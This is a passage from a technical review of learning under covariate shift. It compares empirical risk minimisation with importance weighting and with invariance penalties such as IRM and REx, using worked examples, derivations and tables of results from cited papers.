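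$$\lambda B \|m\|_{\mathcal{H}}^2 + \frac{B \log n}{n} \sum_{j} \frac{\mu_j}{\mu_j + \lambda B}.$$

The first term is the error from smoothing too much, and the second is the error from fitting noise. The $\mu_j$ are the kernel's eigenvalues, and the sum is roughly the number of components of $f$ that the penalty barely shrinks. If $\mu_j$ falls like $1/j^2$, raising $B$ from 1 to 8 halves the best $\lambda$ and multiplies the data needed for a given accuracy by about eight.

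Someone who tunes $\lambda$ by ordinary cross-validation will therefore tend to smooth too much, because the validation errors reflect the training mix. Importance-weighted cross-validation multiplies each validation error by its density ratio, and Kimura and Hino show that this makes the estimated risk almost unbiased. They also cite experiments by Kouw and Loog in which weighted risk estimates were consistently too low. An unbiased estimate can still be too low in most samples if it is far too high in the few that contain rare examples with very large weights.

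Instead of adding a penalty, one can minimise the average loss over all functions whose norm is at most that of $m$. This is also optimal without a shift, but Ma and colleagues prove that with a shift it can be strictly worse than ridge regression, even though the limit on the norm is correct.

A correct restriction can increase error in deployment. Suppose there are two inputs, A and B, with $m(A) = 1$ and $m(B) = 0$. A makes up 99% of training and B makes up 99% of deployment. We know that $f(A) + f(B)$ cannot exceed 1, but the average labels in the sample happen to be 1.1 for A and 0 for B. The two fitted values must therefore fall by a total of 0.1. Least squares lowers the value at B by nearly all of this amount, because B has few examples, and returns 1.099 for A and −0.099 for B. The restriction slightly reduces the mean squared error in the training mix, from 0.0099 to 0.0098, but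 raises it in deployment from 0.0001 to 0.0098.

If the density ratio is unbounded but its average square is finite, Ma and colleagues use weights and cap the largest ones. This method is also minimax optimal up to logarithmic factors.

All of these results assume that $\mathcal{H}$ contains $m$. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) drops this assumption and proves that kernel ridge regression converges to the best approximation of $m$ in $\mathcal{H}$ under the input distribution that the weights imply. Equal weights imply the training distribution, and density ratios the deployment distribution. If $\mathcal{H}$ contains $m$, each of these approximations is $m$, so the weights affect only the variance.

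The best approximations can differ for linear and polynomial kernels, for kernels built from a fixed number of random features, and for additive kernels, which rule out interactions between inputs. For a Gaussian kernel they coincide in the limit, because its functions can approximate any reasonable $m$ as closely as one likes. But a finite sample can be far from that limit. Gogolashvili and colleagues simulated a Gaussian kernel with training inputs centred on 0 and deployment inputs centred on 1.5. When $m$ was a smooth curve, unweighted regression did slightly better at its best $\lambda$. When $m$ was almost a step function, which the kernel represents poorly, weighting did better. With a linear model, weighting clearly helped even for the smooth curve.

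### Why ERM is both optimal and suboptimal

These papers seem to contradict each other partly because they use "ERM" for different methods and partly because they make different assumptions about the model class.

| Model class | Method without weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parametric, contains the true label distribution | Maximum likelihood | Optimal up to constants (Ge and colleagues) |
| Kernel class, contains $m$ | Ridge penalty suited to the shift | Optimal up to logarithmic factors if the density ratio is bounded (Ma and colleagues) |
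| Kernel class, contains $m$ | Fixed limit on the norm | Can be suboptimal (Ma and colleagues) |
| Kernel class, does not contain $m$ | Ridge penalty | Converges to the best approximation for training (Gogolashvili and colleagues) |
| Any finite class close to $m$ | Lowest average loss | Error can be $C$ times as large as necessary (Amortila and colleagues) |

"Suboptimal" also has two meanings. With a fixed limit on the norm and a bounded density ratio, ERM still approaches $m$ but needs more data than necessary. When the class doesn't contain $m$, a gap between the ERM estimate and $m$ remains however much data is used.

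The two papers also use different standards for "optimal". Ge and colleagues' bounds hold for each pair of training and deployment distributions. Ma and colleagues consider the hardest pair whose density ratio stays below $B$, so for an easier pair another method might do much better than the one they call optimal.

### Weighting in a learned representation

With many inputs, most of the variation in the density ratio may have nothing to do with the label. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) try to remove this irrelevant variation in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*. They first train a network to extract a few features that predict the label. They then estimate the density ratio of those features and use it as the weight when fitting a predictor to them.

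The density ratio of the features is the average of the original ratio among training inputs that share the same features. If the features $U$ keep all the information that the input has about the label, this averaging leaves the expected weighted loss unchanged and reduces its variance by

$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[\ell^2\, \mathrm{Var}(w(X) \mid U)\big].$$

In one of their examples, the probability of "yes" depends on a single input, and the other inputs shift without affecting it. Each irrelevant input is uniform between 0 and 1 in training and has density $1 + \tau(2x - 1)$ in deployment. Weighting by all the inputs multiplies the leading term of the excess risk by $1 + \tau^2/3$ for each irrelevant input. With ten irrelevant inputs and $\tau = 0.9$, weighting by all the inputs would need about 11 times as much data to match weighting by the relevant input alone.

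This supports a better way of weighting, but only indirectly supports weighting at all. The predictor in that example always gives the same probability, so it is misspecified by design. A model flexible enough to use the relevant input would approach $m(x)$ without weights. If the learned features lose information about the label, the label's conditional expectation given those features can differ between training and deployment, as it did when the hospitals removed age.

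The experiments compare weighted with unweighted training on the same kind of learned features. The table gives the average deployment accuracy over ten runs.

| Data | Unweighted | Weights from original inputs | Weights from learned features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle (simulated) | 95.2% | 96.4% | 97.0% |
| Moon (simulated) | 84.8% | 81.6% | 91.1% |
| Blood | 63.0% | 66.0% | 74.4% |
| Breast cancer | 90.6% | 90.6% | 92.2% |
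| Haberman | 66.7% | 66.7% | 70.0% |
| Office-Caltech (photographs) | 66.7% | 67.2% | 68.9% |

Weights from the learned features gave the highest accuracy on all six datasets. On the Moon dataset, weights from the original inputs gave lower accuracy than using no weights. For stability, Jiao and colleagues raised the estimated ratios to a power of at most 1, so these experiments don't test the full density ratios that their theory covers.

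The method's advantage over ordinary training depended on whether the networks were pretrained. On Office-Caltech, Jiao and colleagues trained on three sources of photographs and tested on the fourth. When the networks started from random weights, their method beat ordinary training on all four sources, for example by 77% to 59% on pictures from Amazon. When the networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, ordinary training won on three of the four, and reached 96% on the Amazon pictures against 86% for their method. The pretrained features seem to have left little for weighting to correct, although the full training procedures also differed in other ways. Someone using a pretrained network therefore has little reason to expect a gain from this method.

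### Finding out whether the class is too small

One can use training labels to detect a poor model class, without labels from deployment. In the straight-line example, the average label at $x = 2$ is 4, but the fitted line predicts 3.05. The errors cancel in the overall average, so one has to check them separately for inputs that are rare in training and common in deployment.

Another check is to compare a weighted fit with an unweighted one. If the class contains $m(x)$, both approach the same function, so they should differ only by sampling error. Here the slopes are 2.37 and 1.63. Such a gap can appear even when the environments share $m(x)$, as in the earlier comparison of linear fits, so the first response should be to try a richer class.

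Waiting for a statistically significant gap is too cautious if the aim is to predict well. With a noise variance of 100, the quadratic predicts better in deployment than the unweighted line from about 530 examples, but the estimated curvature doesn't reach two standard errors until about 2,100.

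## Deciding whether to add an invariance penalty under covariate shift

Importance weighting changes how much each training input counts. An invariance penalty instead adds a term to the training loss that compares the environments. If the environments share $m(x)$ and the model class contains it, this term has nothing to correct. Ordinary training is then the better default, because it has one fewer setting to tune. A penalty does better in some experiments under covariate shift, but in those the deployment inputs lie outside the training range or the label noise differs between environments.

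### The penalty is zero at m(x)

The IRM penalty is the squared slope of each environment's risk as a multiplier $w$ on the predictions moves away from 1. For the predictor $m$ under squared error, the slope in environment $e$ is

$$\frac{d}{dw}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(w\,m(X^e) - Y^e)^2\big]\Big|_{w=1} = 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(m(X^e) - Y^e)\,m(X^e)\big] = 0.$$

The expectation is zero in every environment that shares $m$, for the same reason that the cross term in the split of the risk is zero. The same result holds for cross-entropy if the multiplier acts on the log-odds.

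The risks are also lowest at $m$, so with unlimited data $m$ minimises the IRMv1 objective whatever the value of $\lambda$.

For any other predictor $f$, the slope is $2\,\mathbb{E}[(f(X^e) - m(X^e))\,f(X^e)]$. For example, the earlier model that predicts 0.3 instead of 0.2 at $X = 0$ has a slope of 0.006 in environment A and 0.042 in B. The penalty therefore pushes it towards $m$, but the risk already does so.

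Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, also conclude that methods which only promote invariance should not improve on ERM under covariate shift. They reason that the full input already has a stable relation to the label, so "any predictor is an invariant predictor". The quoted claim is too strong for the IRM penalty, which is positive for the model that predicts 0.3, but the conclusion still holds.

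### How many examples are enough

With limited data, IRM has to estimate the penalty as well as the risk, which might take extra examples. Proposition 4 of Ahuja and colleagues gives a sample size that is enough for each method. It assumes that:

- the loss is squared error, it never exceeds $L$, and its derivative with respect to the multiplier never exceeds $L'$ in size;
- the model class $\mathcal{H}$ is finite and contains $m$;
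- the conditional expectation is the same in every environment, and the support of every environment is the whole input space.

The examples are independent draws from the training mixture. IRM here means choosing the model with the lowest average loss among those whose estimated average penalty is at most $\epsilon$. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the risk of the chosen model in the training mixture is within $\nu$ of the risk of $m$ if the number of examples exceeds

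$$n_{\text{ERM}} = \frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}, \qquad n_{\text{IRM}} = \max\left\{\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{4|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta},\; \frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2}{\delta}\right\}.$$

If $L = L' = 1$, $\nu = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and the class contains a million models, ERM needs about 14,000 examples. The table shows what IRM needs.

| Slack $\epsilon$ | IRM, first term | IRM, second term | Enough for IRM |
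|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14,560 | 5,900 | 14,560 |
| 0.05 | 14,560 | 23,600 | 23,600 |
| 0.0012 | 14,560 | 41 million | 41 million |

The last row is there because of the cow example, where the predictor that used only the background had slopes of ±0.035 and so a penalty of about 0.0012. A slack of 0.1 or 0.05 would not exclude it. Under covariate shift a loose slack does no harm, because the risk alone identifies $m$. But someone who adds the penalty to guard against spurious features needs a tight slack, and the guarantee then requires far more data.

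In the proof, the first term is large enough to bring every model's average loss within $\nu/2$ of its risk. The second makes it likely that $m$ passes the penalty test. If both happen, the chosen model has an average loss no higher than that of $m$, so its risk can exceed that of $m$ by at most $\nu/2 + \nu/2$. The size of the class does not appear in the second term because only $m$ has to pass. Without covariate shift, Ahuja and colleagues need the test to sort every model in the class correctly, so the class size appears in both terms.

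These sample sizes are sufficient, but either method may succeed with far fewer examples, so we can't tell from two upper bounds which method needs more. The gap between 14,000 and 14,560 arises only because the proof for IRM divides the failure probability $\delta$ between two events. The constants are also uncertain, because the proof ends with $\log(4/\delta)$ in the second term where the proposition has $\log(2/\delta)$. Using $\log(4/\delta)$ would raise 23,600 to about 28,000. If predictions and labels can both take any value from 0 to 1, $L'$ is 2, which makes the second term 16 times as large.

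For neural networks, the bounds are far too loose to guide a choice between the methods. Networks with 100,000 32-bit parameters form a finite class, but the ERM bound for that class is about 1.8 billion examples. For any class that large, the first term dominates at slacks of 0.1 and 0.05, and the two bounds are almost equal. Ahuja and colleagues conclude from this that neither method is the clear winner.

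The guarantee also covers only the training mixture. In deployment, the excess risk of either method could be larger by a factor of up to the highest density ratio. By the proposition, each method returns exactly $m$ if $\nu$ is smaller than the gap in risk between any two models in the class. But among a million models with risks between 0 and 1, at least two must have risks within about a millionth of each other. With $\nu$ that small, the ERM bound is about 140 trillion examples.

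### Coloured digits and linear regression

Ahuja and colleagues tested the prediction on their covariate-shift version of the coloured digits, in which colour usually matches the label in training but not in the test. Both methods used the same network, with two hidden layers of 390 units. They chose IRM's penalty weight from four values between 10,000 and 100,000, using a fifth of the training data. Because zero was not among these values, IRM could not reduce to ordinary training.

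The table gives the average test error over ten trials, with standard errors.

| Training examples | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 47.3% ± 0.7 | 42.8% ± 0.9 |
| 5,000 | 23.9% ± 1.2 | 28.9% ± 5.2 |
| 10,000 | 15.8% ± 0.6 | 14.8% ± 0.3 |
| 30,000 | 9.9% ± 0.3 | 11.2% ± 0.6 |
| 60,000 | 8.2% ± 0.4 | 9.6% ± 0.7 |

Each method is ahead at some sample sizes, but only the difference at 1,000 examples is clearly larger than chance would explain. Both improve steadily with more data, as they should if they have the same target. In the versions where the conditional expectation changes, however, more data barely helped ERM.

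IRM and ERM trained for different numbers of steps. IRM took 1,000 gradient steps, with the full penalty applied after step 190. ERM learned more slowly at the same learning rate, so Ahuja and colleagues trained it for 100 passes through the data. In batches of 512, that is about 12,000 steps with 60,000 examples, although the paper reports 118,000. With 1,000 examples, it is about 200 steps. If the batch size was the same throughout, ERM had trained for a fifth as many steps as IRM in the 1,000-example test, IRM's one clear win.

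The regression experiment used two training environments and ten inputs, only some of which affected the label. The conditional expectation of the label was the same in both environments, but strict covariate shift did not hold because the label noise had a standard deviation of 0.2 in one and 2 in the other. ERM was standard linear regression. IRM took 50,000 gradient steps, with a penalty weight between 0 and 0.1. The error was the squared distance between the estimated and true coefficients, averaged over 25 trials.

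| Training examples | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.65 ± 0.06 | 0.57 ± 0.10 |
| 200 | 0.18 ± 0.02 | 0.13 ± 0.02 |
| 500 | 0.08 ± 0.005 | 0.08 ± 0.014 |
| 1,000 | 0.037 ± 0.004 | 0.051 ± 0.007 |
| 1,500 | 0.021 ± 0.002 | 0.045 ± 0.007 |
| 2,000 | 0.018 ± 0.002 | 0.035 ± 0.006 |

Ahuja and colleagues again see no clear winner, which is fair for the table as a whole, but the results differ by sample size. IRM has the lower average error up to 200 examples, and ERM has the lower average error from 1,000 on. At 2,000 examples IRM's error is about twice ERM's, though both are small enough that the difference matters little in practice. With plenty of data, then, the penalty brought no benefit here and lost some precision.

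### Simulations with unequal noise

A bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Can Invariant Risk Minimization resist the temptation of learning spurious correlations?* (van Lith, 2022), seems to contradict this. Van Lith simulated a similar regression with three training environments and 1,000 samples. Some inputs affect the label with a coefficient of 1, and the others are irrelevant. The standard deviation of the relevant inputs differs between environments. In most runs the label noise has the same standard deviation as those inputs, so the noise also differs between environments.

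| Scales of the environments | Label noise | ERM error | IRM error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 2, 5 | Constant | 0.0002 | 0.0012 |
| 0.2, 2, 5 | Grows with the scale | 0.0098 | 0.0026 |
| 3.2, 5, 8 | Grows with the scale | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| 4.2, 6, 9 | Grows with the scale | 0.034 | 0.042 |
| 15.2, 17, 20 | Grows with the scale | 0.227 | 3.04 |

IRM's error is about a quarter of ERM's in the second row and 13 times ERM's in the last, even though the conditional expectation is the same across environments in every row.

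Part of the difference may come from the data rather than the penalty. In the thesis, IRM's penalty weight was chosen by IRM's error in the last training environment. If that environment was used only for validation, IRM learned from two environments and ERM from three. We can calculate how this would affect least squares with no penalty. With constant noise, leaving out the last environment would multiply the expected error by about 7, because its widely spread inputs are the most informative. The reported errors differ by a factor of 6. When the noise grows with the scale, the last environment is also by far the noisiest, and leaving it out would halve the expected error.

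Halving does not account for all of IRM's advantage in the second row, and the penalty can explain the rest. Take one relevant input with coefficient $\beta_1$ and one irrelevant input with coefficient $\beta_2$ and variance 1. In an environment with scale $\sigma_e$, the slope is

$$2\big(\beta_2^2 - \sigma_e^2\,\beta_1(1 - \beta_1)\big).$$

If the scales are very different, the slope can be zero in every environment only when $\beta_2$ is zero and $\beta_1$ is 0 or 1. The risk is higher at $\beta_1 = 0$, which leaves $\beta_1 = 1$. With the penalty, the differences in scale therefore serve as evidence that the second input is irrelevant. Pooled least squares does not use this evidence, so the penalty has an advantage in small or noisy samples. The advantage disappears as the data grow, because ERM then also finds $\beta_2 = 0$.

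In the last row the scales are close together, so they provide little such evidence. Nearly all of IRM's error there is in the irrelevant coefficients. The estimated slopes are also very noisy, and the penalty squares them. Multiplying all the labels and predictions by 10 multiplies the risk by 100 and the penalty by 10,000, so the same $\lambda$ becomes 100 times as strong. The thesis used the same list of penalty weights, from 0 to 0.1, at every scale. It attributes the failure to too large a weight, chosen in an environment too noisy to evaluate it reliably. Anyone who uses the penalty for regression should therefore standardise the labels first and include zero among the candidate weights.

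### Inputs outside the training range

The strongest results for a penalty come from mechanics. Yuan, Park and Lejeune (2022), in *Towards Out of Distribution Generalization for Problems in Mechanics*, turned images of handwritten digits into simulated blocks of material. The background of each block has stiffness 1, and the brightest parts of the digit have stiffness $s$. The label is the change in the block's stored energy when the simulation stretches it in both directions. Because the simulation calculates the label from the input, $m(x)$ is the same in every environment and there is no label noise.

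The two training environments have $s = 100$ and $s = 90$, with 2,000 examples each, and the test environments have $s = 75$ and $s = 50$. Yuan and colleagues compared ERM with three penalties: IRM; risk extrapolation (REx), which penalises differences between the environments' risks; and inter-gradient alignment (IGA), which penalises differences between the gradients of those risks. They tested a fully connected network and a convolutional one, and repeated both experiments with letters instead of digits.

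All three penalties had lower test errors than ERM in every case. The table gives the root mean squared errors of ERM and of the penalty that did best on the test data. The last column is the standard deviation of the labels, which is the error of always predicting the test environment's average label.

| Data and network | Test $s$ | ERM | Best penalty | Constant prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
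| Digits, fully connected | 75 | 55.5 | 39.9 (IRM) | 48.2 |
| | 50 | 92.5 | 44.2 (IRM) | 44.9 |
| Digits, convolutional | 75 | 22.5 | 8.8 (REx) | 48.2 |
| | 50 | 35.8 | 7.9 (REx) | 44.9 |
| Letters, fully connected | 75 | 87.2 | 52.2 (IGA) | 86.3 |
| | 50 | 167.6 | 95.0 (IGA) | 79.6 |
| Letters, convolutional | 75 | 80.8 | 30.3 (IGA) | 86.3 |
| | 50 | 162.5 | 54.3 (IGA) | 79.6 |

These results do not contradict Proposition 4, because the test inputs are outside the training support. No training block contains a digit as soft as those in the test environments. As in the example of the older patients, the training risks and the IRM penalty depend only on predictions for training inputs. The penalties must therefore have helped by changing which network training reached, out of the many that fit the training data well.

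Some of IRM's benefit looks like ordinary regularisation. On the digits, the fully connected network trained with ERM had an error of 2.0 on its training data and 20.9 on validation data from the same environments, which suggests overfitting. IRM reduced the validation error to 16.5, even though the validation data involved no shift. A fair test would give ERM its own tuned regulariser, such as weight decay or early stopping, but the settings Yuan and colleagues list for ERM include neither.

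The tuning also kept the penalties strong. Yuan and colleagues chose the penalty weights on validation data from the training environments, which avoids using the test data. But they discarded any weight too small to change the course of training, regardless of its validation error. In one case they discarded $10^{-7}$ and kept $10^{-6}$. Because the labels average about 559, even a weight of $10^{-6}$ is equivalent to about 0.3 for labels that average 1.

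An invariance penalty can reduce error substantially and still leave it high. For the fully connected network on digits, IRM halved ERM's error at $s = 50$ but did only slightly better than a constant prediction. REx with the convolutional network did much better, with about a fifth of the constant's error. A penalty is therefore worth trying when deployment inputs lie beyond the training range and nobody can collect more data. But no method was best in every case, and the training data gave no reliable way to tell which would be.

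### When no available model equals m(x)

If the model class does not contain $m$, the best available model may have non-zero slopes, and the penalty can then make the predictions worse. The earlier straight-line example shows how, here with the line through the origin to keep the algebra short. Let $f(x) = \beta x$ and $m(x) = x^2$, where $x$ is 0, 1 or 2. One training environment has these inputs in the proportions 45%, 45% and 10%, and the other in the proportions 10%, 45% and 45%.

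With $q_e = \mathbb{E}[(X^e)^2]$ and $c_e = \mathbb{E}[X^e Y^e]$, the penalty in environment $e$ is

$$4\beta^2\,(q_e\beta - c_e)^2.$$

*From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) derives the same expression, up to a constant, for a model with a single coefficient. The penalty is zero at $\beta = 0$ and at $\beta = c_e/q_e$, the best slope for that environment. This slope would be the same in both environments if $m(x)$ were a line through the origin, but here it is 1.47 in the first and 1.80 in the second, only because the inputs have different proportions. The only line with no penalty in both environments is $\beta = 0$, which predicts zero for every input.

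| Line | Excess risk, averaged over the two environments |
|---|---|
| ERM, $\beta = 1.71$ | 0.32 |
| IRM with a small penalty weight, $\beta \approx 1.75$ | 0.32 |
| IRM with $\lambda$ above about 11, $\beta \approx 0$ | 4.8 |

As $\lambda$ grows, the best slope at first moves only slightly, from 1.71 to about 1.75. At a weight of about 11, the best line suddenly becomes one that predicts almost zero, because the line with slope 1.75 still has a penalty of 0.42 and its lower risk no longer makes up for it. An algorithm that starts near 1.75 might stay there, so in practice the result could also depend on the starting point. A quadratic model would avoid the problem because it contains $m$, where the penalty is zero.

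A positive penalty at the best available model therefore does not by itself show that $m$ differs between environments, because the model class may be too small. As with the comparison of weighted and unweighted fits, the first thing to try is a richer class.

Losing some accuracy can be worthwhile when a feature is spurious. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* tested penalty weights from 10 to 100 on text in which a planted actor cue predicted the class. Every weight reduced reliance on the cue compared with ERM, but the weight that reduced it most did not give the best accuracy. At 100, the models overcorrected for one class and relied on the cue in the opposite direction. Under covariate shift, a well-specified model has no such dependence to remove, so any accuracy lost to the penalty brings no benefit.

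### Equalising risks

Risk extrapolation compares the environments' risks instead of their slopes. The version that Krueger and colleagues recommend minimises, up to a rescaling of $\lambda$,

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}_{tr}|}\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(f) + \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_e\big(R^e(f)\big).$$

Variance risk extrapolation (V-REx) minimises the average risk plus a penalty for differences in risk between environments. Krueger and colleagues argue that V-REx, unlike IRM, can help under covariate shift when the model class is too small. A model from such a class tends to fit common inputs at the expense of rare ones, so its risk is higher in an environment where those rare inputs are common. Reducing that difference in risk pushes the model to fit the rare inputs better. In the example of a straight line fitted to a curve, V-REx can favour $2x - 0.5$, whose error is the same size at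 every input.

The weakness, which Krueger and colleagues acknowledge, is that a high risk can come from noisy labels as well as a poor fit. If the noise depends on the input, environments with different mixes of inputs have different risks even at $m$. Suppose that $m(0) = 0.5$ and $m(1) = 0.9$ and that, as before, $X = 1$ in 90% of cases in environment A and 30% in B. For a yes/no label, the noise is $m(x)(1 - m(x))$, which is 0.25 at $X = 0$ and 0.09 at $X = 1$.

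| Predictor | Risk in A | Risk in B | IRM slope in A | IRM slope in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $m$ (0.5 and 0.9) | 0.106 | 0.202 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 for every case | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.36 | −0.12 |

No predictor has lower risk than $m$ in either environment, but the risk of $m$ differs between the two. The best way to make the risks exactly equal, with predictions between 0 and 1, is to predict 0.5 for everyone. That more than doubles the risk in A and also raises it in B. IRM does not penalise $m$ here, because both slopes are zero at $m$.

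$m$ still minimises the REx objective for $\lambda$ up to about 21. At $\lambda = 50$, the REx prediction for $X = 1$ is 0.59 instead of 0.9, and it approaches 0.5 as $\lambda$ grows further.

*Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) explains that REx multiplies the gradient from environment $e$ by $1 + 2\lambda(R^e - \bar{R})$, where $\bar{R}$ is the average risk. If an environment's risk is far enough below the average, this factor is negative and training raises the risk there. In the example, this happens in A once $\lambda$ exceeds about 10. The paper suggests that the reversal can be useful because it can undo memorisation, which lowers the risk only in the environment whose examples the network has memorised. But A has a low risk because its labels are easier to predict, and the penalty works the same way in both cases.

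Krueger and colleagues avoid the problem in their theory by assuming that the unavoidable error is the same at every input. With this assumption and a wide enough range of interventions on the inputs, they prove that equal risks identify the causal relation between the inputs and the label. When they broke the assumption in simulations by varying the label noise between environments, REx performed poorly and IRM did well.

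In the coloured-digit experiments where REx clearly beat IRM, the relation between colour and label changed along with the input distribution, so the results don't isolate the effect of covariate shift. The methods performed similarly on three image collections, where a shared $m(x)$ is more plausible because people labelled the images.

| Image collection | ERM | IRM | REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 77.4% | 78.1% | 77.9% |
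| PACS | 85.7% | 84.4% | 85.8% |
| OfficeHome | 67.5% | 66.6% | 66.7% |

These are accuracies in environments that supplied no training data, and no method led on all three collections.

Someone who still wants to equalise performance can compare excess risks, which are the risks minus the lowest risk attainable in each environment. In the example, $m$ would have zero excess risk in both A and B. Estimating the lowest attainable risk is difficult because it requires a separate, good model for each environment and enough labelled data to train it.

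## What to do when the conditional expectation changes

If the average label for a given input differs between environments, more data of the same kind cannot fix the errors of ordinary training. In some problems IRM can find a rule that holds in every environment, but it needs varied environments and a lot of data, and a simpler remedy often works.

### An effect of the label among the inputs

The worked example in Arjovsky and colleagues' 2019 paper has two inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$. $X_1$ has variance $s^2$, the label $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise of variance $s^2$, and $X_2$ is $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. Only $s^2$ differs between environments. For example, $X_1$ could be a patient's exposure to a toxin, $Y$ the severity of the illness, and $X_2$ the dose of medicine doctors give in response, each measured relative to its average.

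Both inputs are noisy clues to $Y$. With normal noise, the best prediction weights each clue by the inverse of its error variance:

$$m^e(x_1, x_2) = \frac{1}{1+s^2}\,x_1 + \frac{s^2}{1+s^2}\,x_2.$$

The coefficients on $(X_1, X_2)$ are (0.5, 0.5) at $s^2 = 1$ and (0.2, 0.8) at $s^2 = 4$, so the conditional expectation of the label given both inputs changes between environments. The average label given $X_1$ alone is $X_1$ in every environment, so the stable rule has coefficients (1, 0).

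Pooling equal amounts of data from the two environments gives the same linear fit as a single environment with $s^2 = 2.5$, because the averages that determine the fit are linear in $s^2$. The coefficients are (0.29, 0.71). In other proportions, the weight on $X_2$ still lies between 0.5 and 0.8, so ERM does not converge to (1, 0), however much data it gets from these environments.

Suppose the model goes to a hospital with $s^2 = 4$ that gives every patient the same dose, so $X_2$ is always 0.

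| Rule | Risk in training, $s^2 = 1$ | Risk in training, $s^2 = 4$ | Risk at the equal-dose hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for $s^2 = 1$: (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 1.25 | 5.00 |
| Best for $s^2 = 4$: (0.2, 0.8) | 0.68 | 0.80 | 6.56 |
| Pooled: (0.29, 0.71) | 0.59 | 0.84 | 6.04 |
| Stable: (1, 0) | 1.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The stable rule performs worst of the four in training but best at the new hospital. Poor coverage does not explain this reversal, because patients with an average dose occur in training at every level of exposure. No rule can have a risk below 4 at the equal-dose hospital, so (1, 0) is the ideal predictor if $s^2$ never exceeds 4.

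The IRM penalty can identify it. For a rule with coefficients $(a, b)$, half the slope in each environment is

$$b^2 + s^2\,(a^2 + 2ab + 2b^2 - a - 2b).$$

The pooled rule has slopes of +0.61 and −0.61, which cancel in the pooled data but not in the penalty. The expression can be zero at two different values of $s^2$ only if $b = 0$ and $a$ is 0 or 1. Of these two values of $a$, $a = 1$ has the lower risk.

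### What IRM promises

Ahuja and colleagues extend both halves of this example to general linear problems. With unlimited data, ERM finds the stable rule only if the association between the inputs and the label's noise averages exactly zero over the training mixture. In the example, the association between $X_2$ and the noise is $s^2$, which is always positive, so its average cannot be zero.

Their Proposition 5 is the corresponding guarantee for IRM. The label is a linear function of some causes plus noise, and the noise has the same variance in every environment and is independent of the causes. The inputs are a linear mixture of these causes and other variables, which may depend on the label in any way. Some linear rule with coefficients $\beta^*$ recovers the stable prediction from the inputs. The model class is finite, contains that rule, and excludes rules with coefficients close to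 zero. If the environments are also diverse enough, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every solution with slack $\epsilon/2$ satisfies $\|\hat\beta - \beta^*\|^2 \le \epsilon$ once the number of examples exceeds

$$\frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}.$$

With $L' = 1$, a million models and $\delta = 0.05$, about 28,000 examples are enough to bring the coefficients within 0.32 of $\beta^*$. For a distance of 0.1, the bound rises to 2.8 million, because it grows 16-fold each time the distance is halved. Unlike Proposition 4, which covers covariate shift, this result has no counterpart for ERM.

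The diversity requirement is harder to meet than the sample size requirement. For a linear rule $\beta$, each environment's slope in the penalty is the dot product of $\beta$ with the gradient of that environment's risk, so the penalty is zero when $\beta$ is perpendicular to every environment's gradient. Ahuja and colleagues require that the gradients span the whole space for every rule some distance from $\beta^*$. Only the zero rule is then perpendicular to them all, and the class excludes it.

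A version of this condition taken from Arjovsky and colleagues requires more than $2n - 1$ environments for $n$ inputs, so ten inputs would need at least 20 hospitals. This many is sufficient but not always necessary, since two environments were enough in the two-input example. The number grows much faster for polynomial rules. Ten inputs and their pairwise products make 110 terms, which would require at least 220 environments by the same formula.

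Advait Parulekar and Sanjay Shakkottai found an error in the first published proof of Proposition 5. In the corrected proof, a rule with a small penalty cannot be far from $\beta^*$, because it would then have to be smaller than the class allows. The diversity threshold in this proof still has a different constant from the one in the main statement, so the condition is more useful as a warning about similar environments than as a number to check.

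### Three more sets of coloured digits

Ahuja and colleagues tested IRM on three sets of coloured digits in which the conditional expectation changes. In all three, they flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a model that uses only shape cannot get its error below 25%.

In the original, anti-causal version, the colour depends on the final label. In the confounded version, it depends on whether the label was flipped. A digit is green if its label was flipped and red if not, with exceptions in 10%, 20% and 90% of cases in the three environments. Colour alone barely predicts the label, because flips are equally common for both labels. But colour and shape together are informative. A green digit of 5 or more has the label 1 with probability 0.25, 0.43 and 0.96 in the three environments. Anyone looking for spurious features by comparing each one with the label separately would miss this.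 The hybrid version uses the anti-causal rule for 80% of digits and the confounded rule for the rest.

| Version | ERM, 5,000 examples | IRM, 5,000 examples | ERM, 60,000 examples | IRM, 60,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | 75.2% | 74.9% | 72.0% | 32.8% |
| Confounded | 67.9% | 67.6% | 67.6% | 44.9% |
| Hybrid | 62.9% | 61.1% | 59.7% | 32.8% |

These are errors in the test environment, where guessing would give 50%. ERM does worse than guessing at both sample sizes. With 60,000 examples, IRM does much better than ERM, though it only slightly beats guessing on the confounded digits. With 5,000, it is no better than ERM. Proposition 5 doesn't cover these experiments, which use neural networks and only two training environments.

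Ahuja and colleagues' linear regressions, with ten inputs and two training environments, show a smaller benefit from IRM. In the anti-causal version with 2,000 examples, the squared distance from the stable coefficients was 0.77 for ERM and 0.54 for IRM. IRM's distance was 0.53 with 1,000 examples, so doubling the data did not reduce it. The small number of environments may have contributed, since two is far fewer than the 20 in the general condition. The penalty weight may also have contributed, because they chose it on data from the training environments, where effects of the label are useful for prediction. In the confounded version both methods reached 0.07, because ERM's bias was already small.

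### Too few environments

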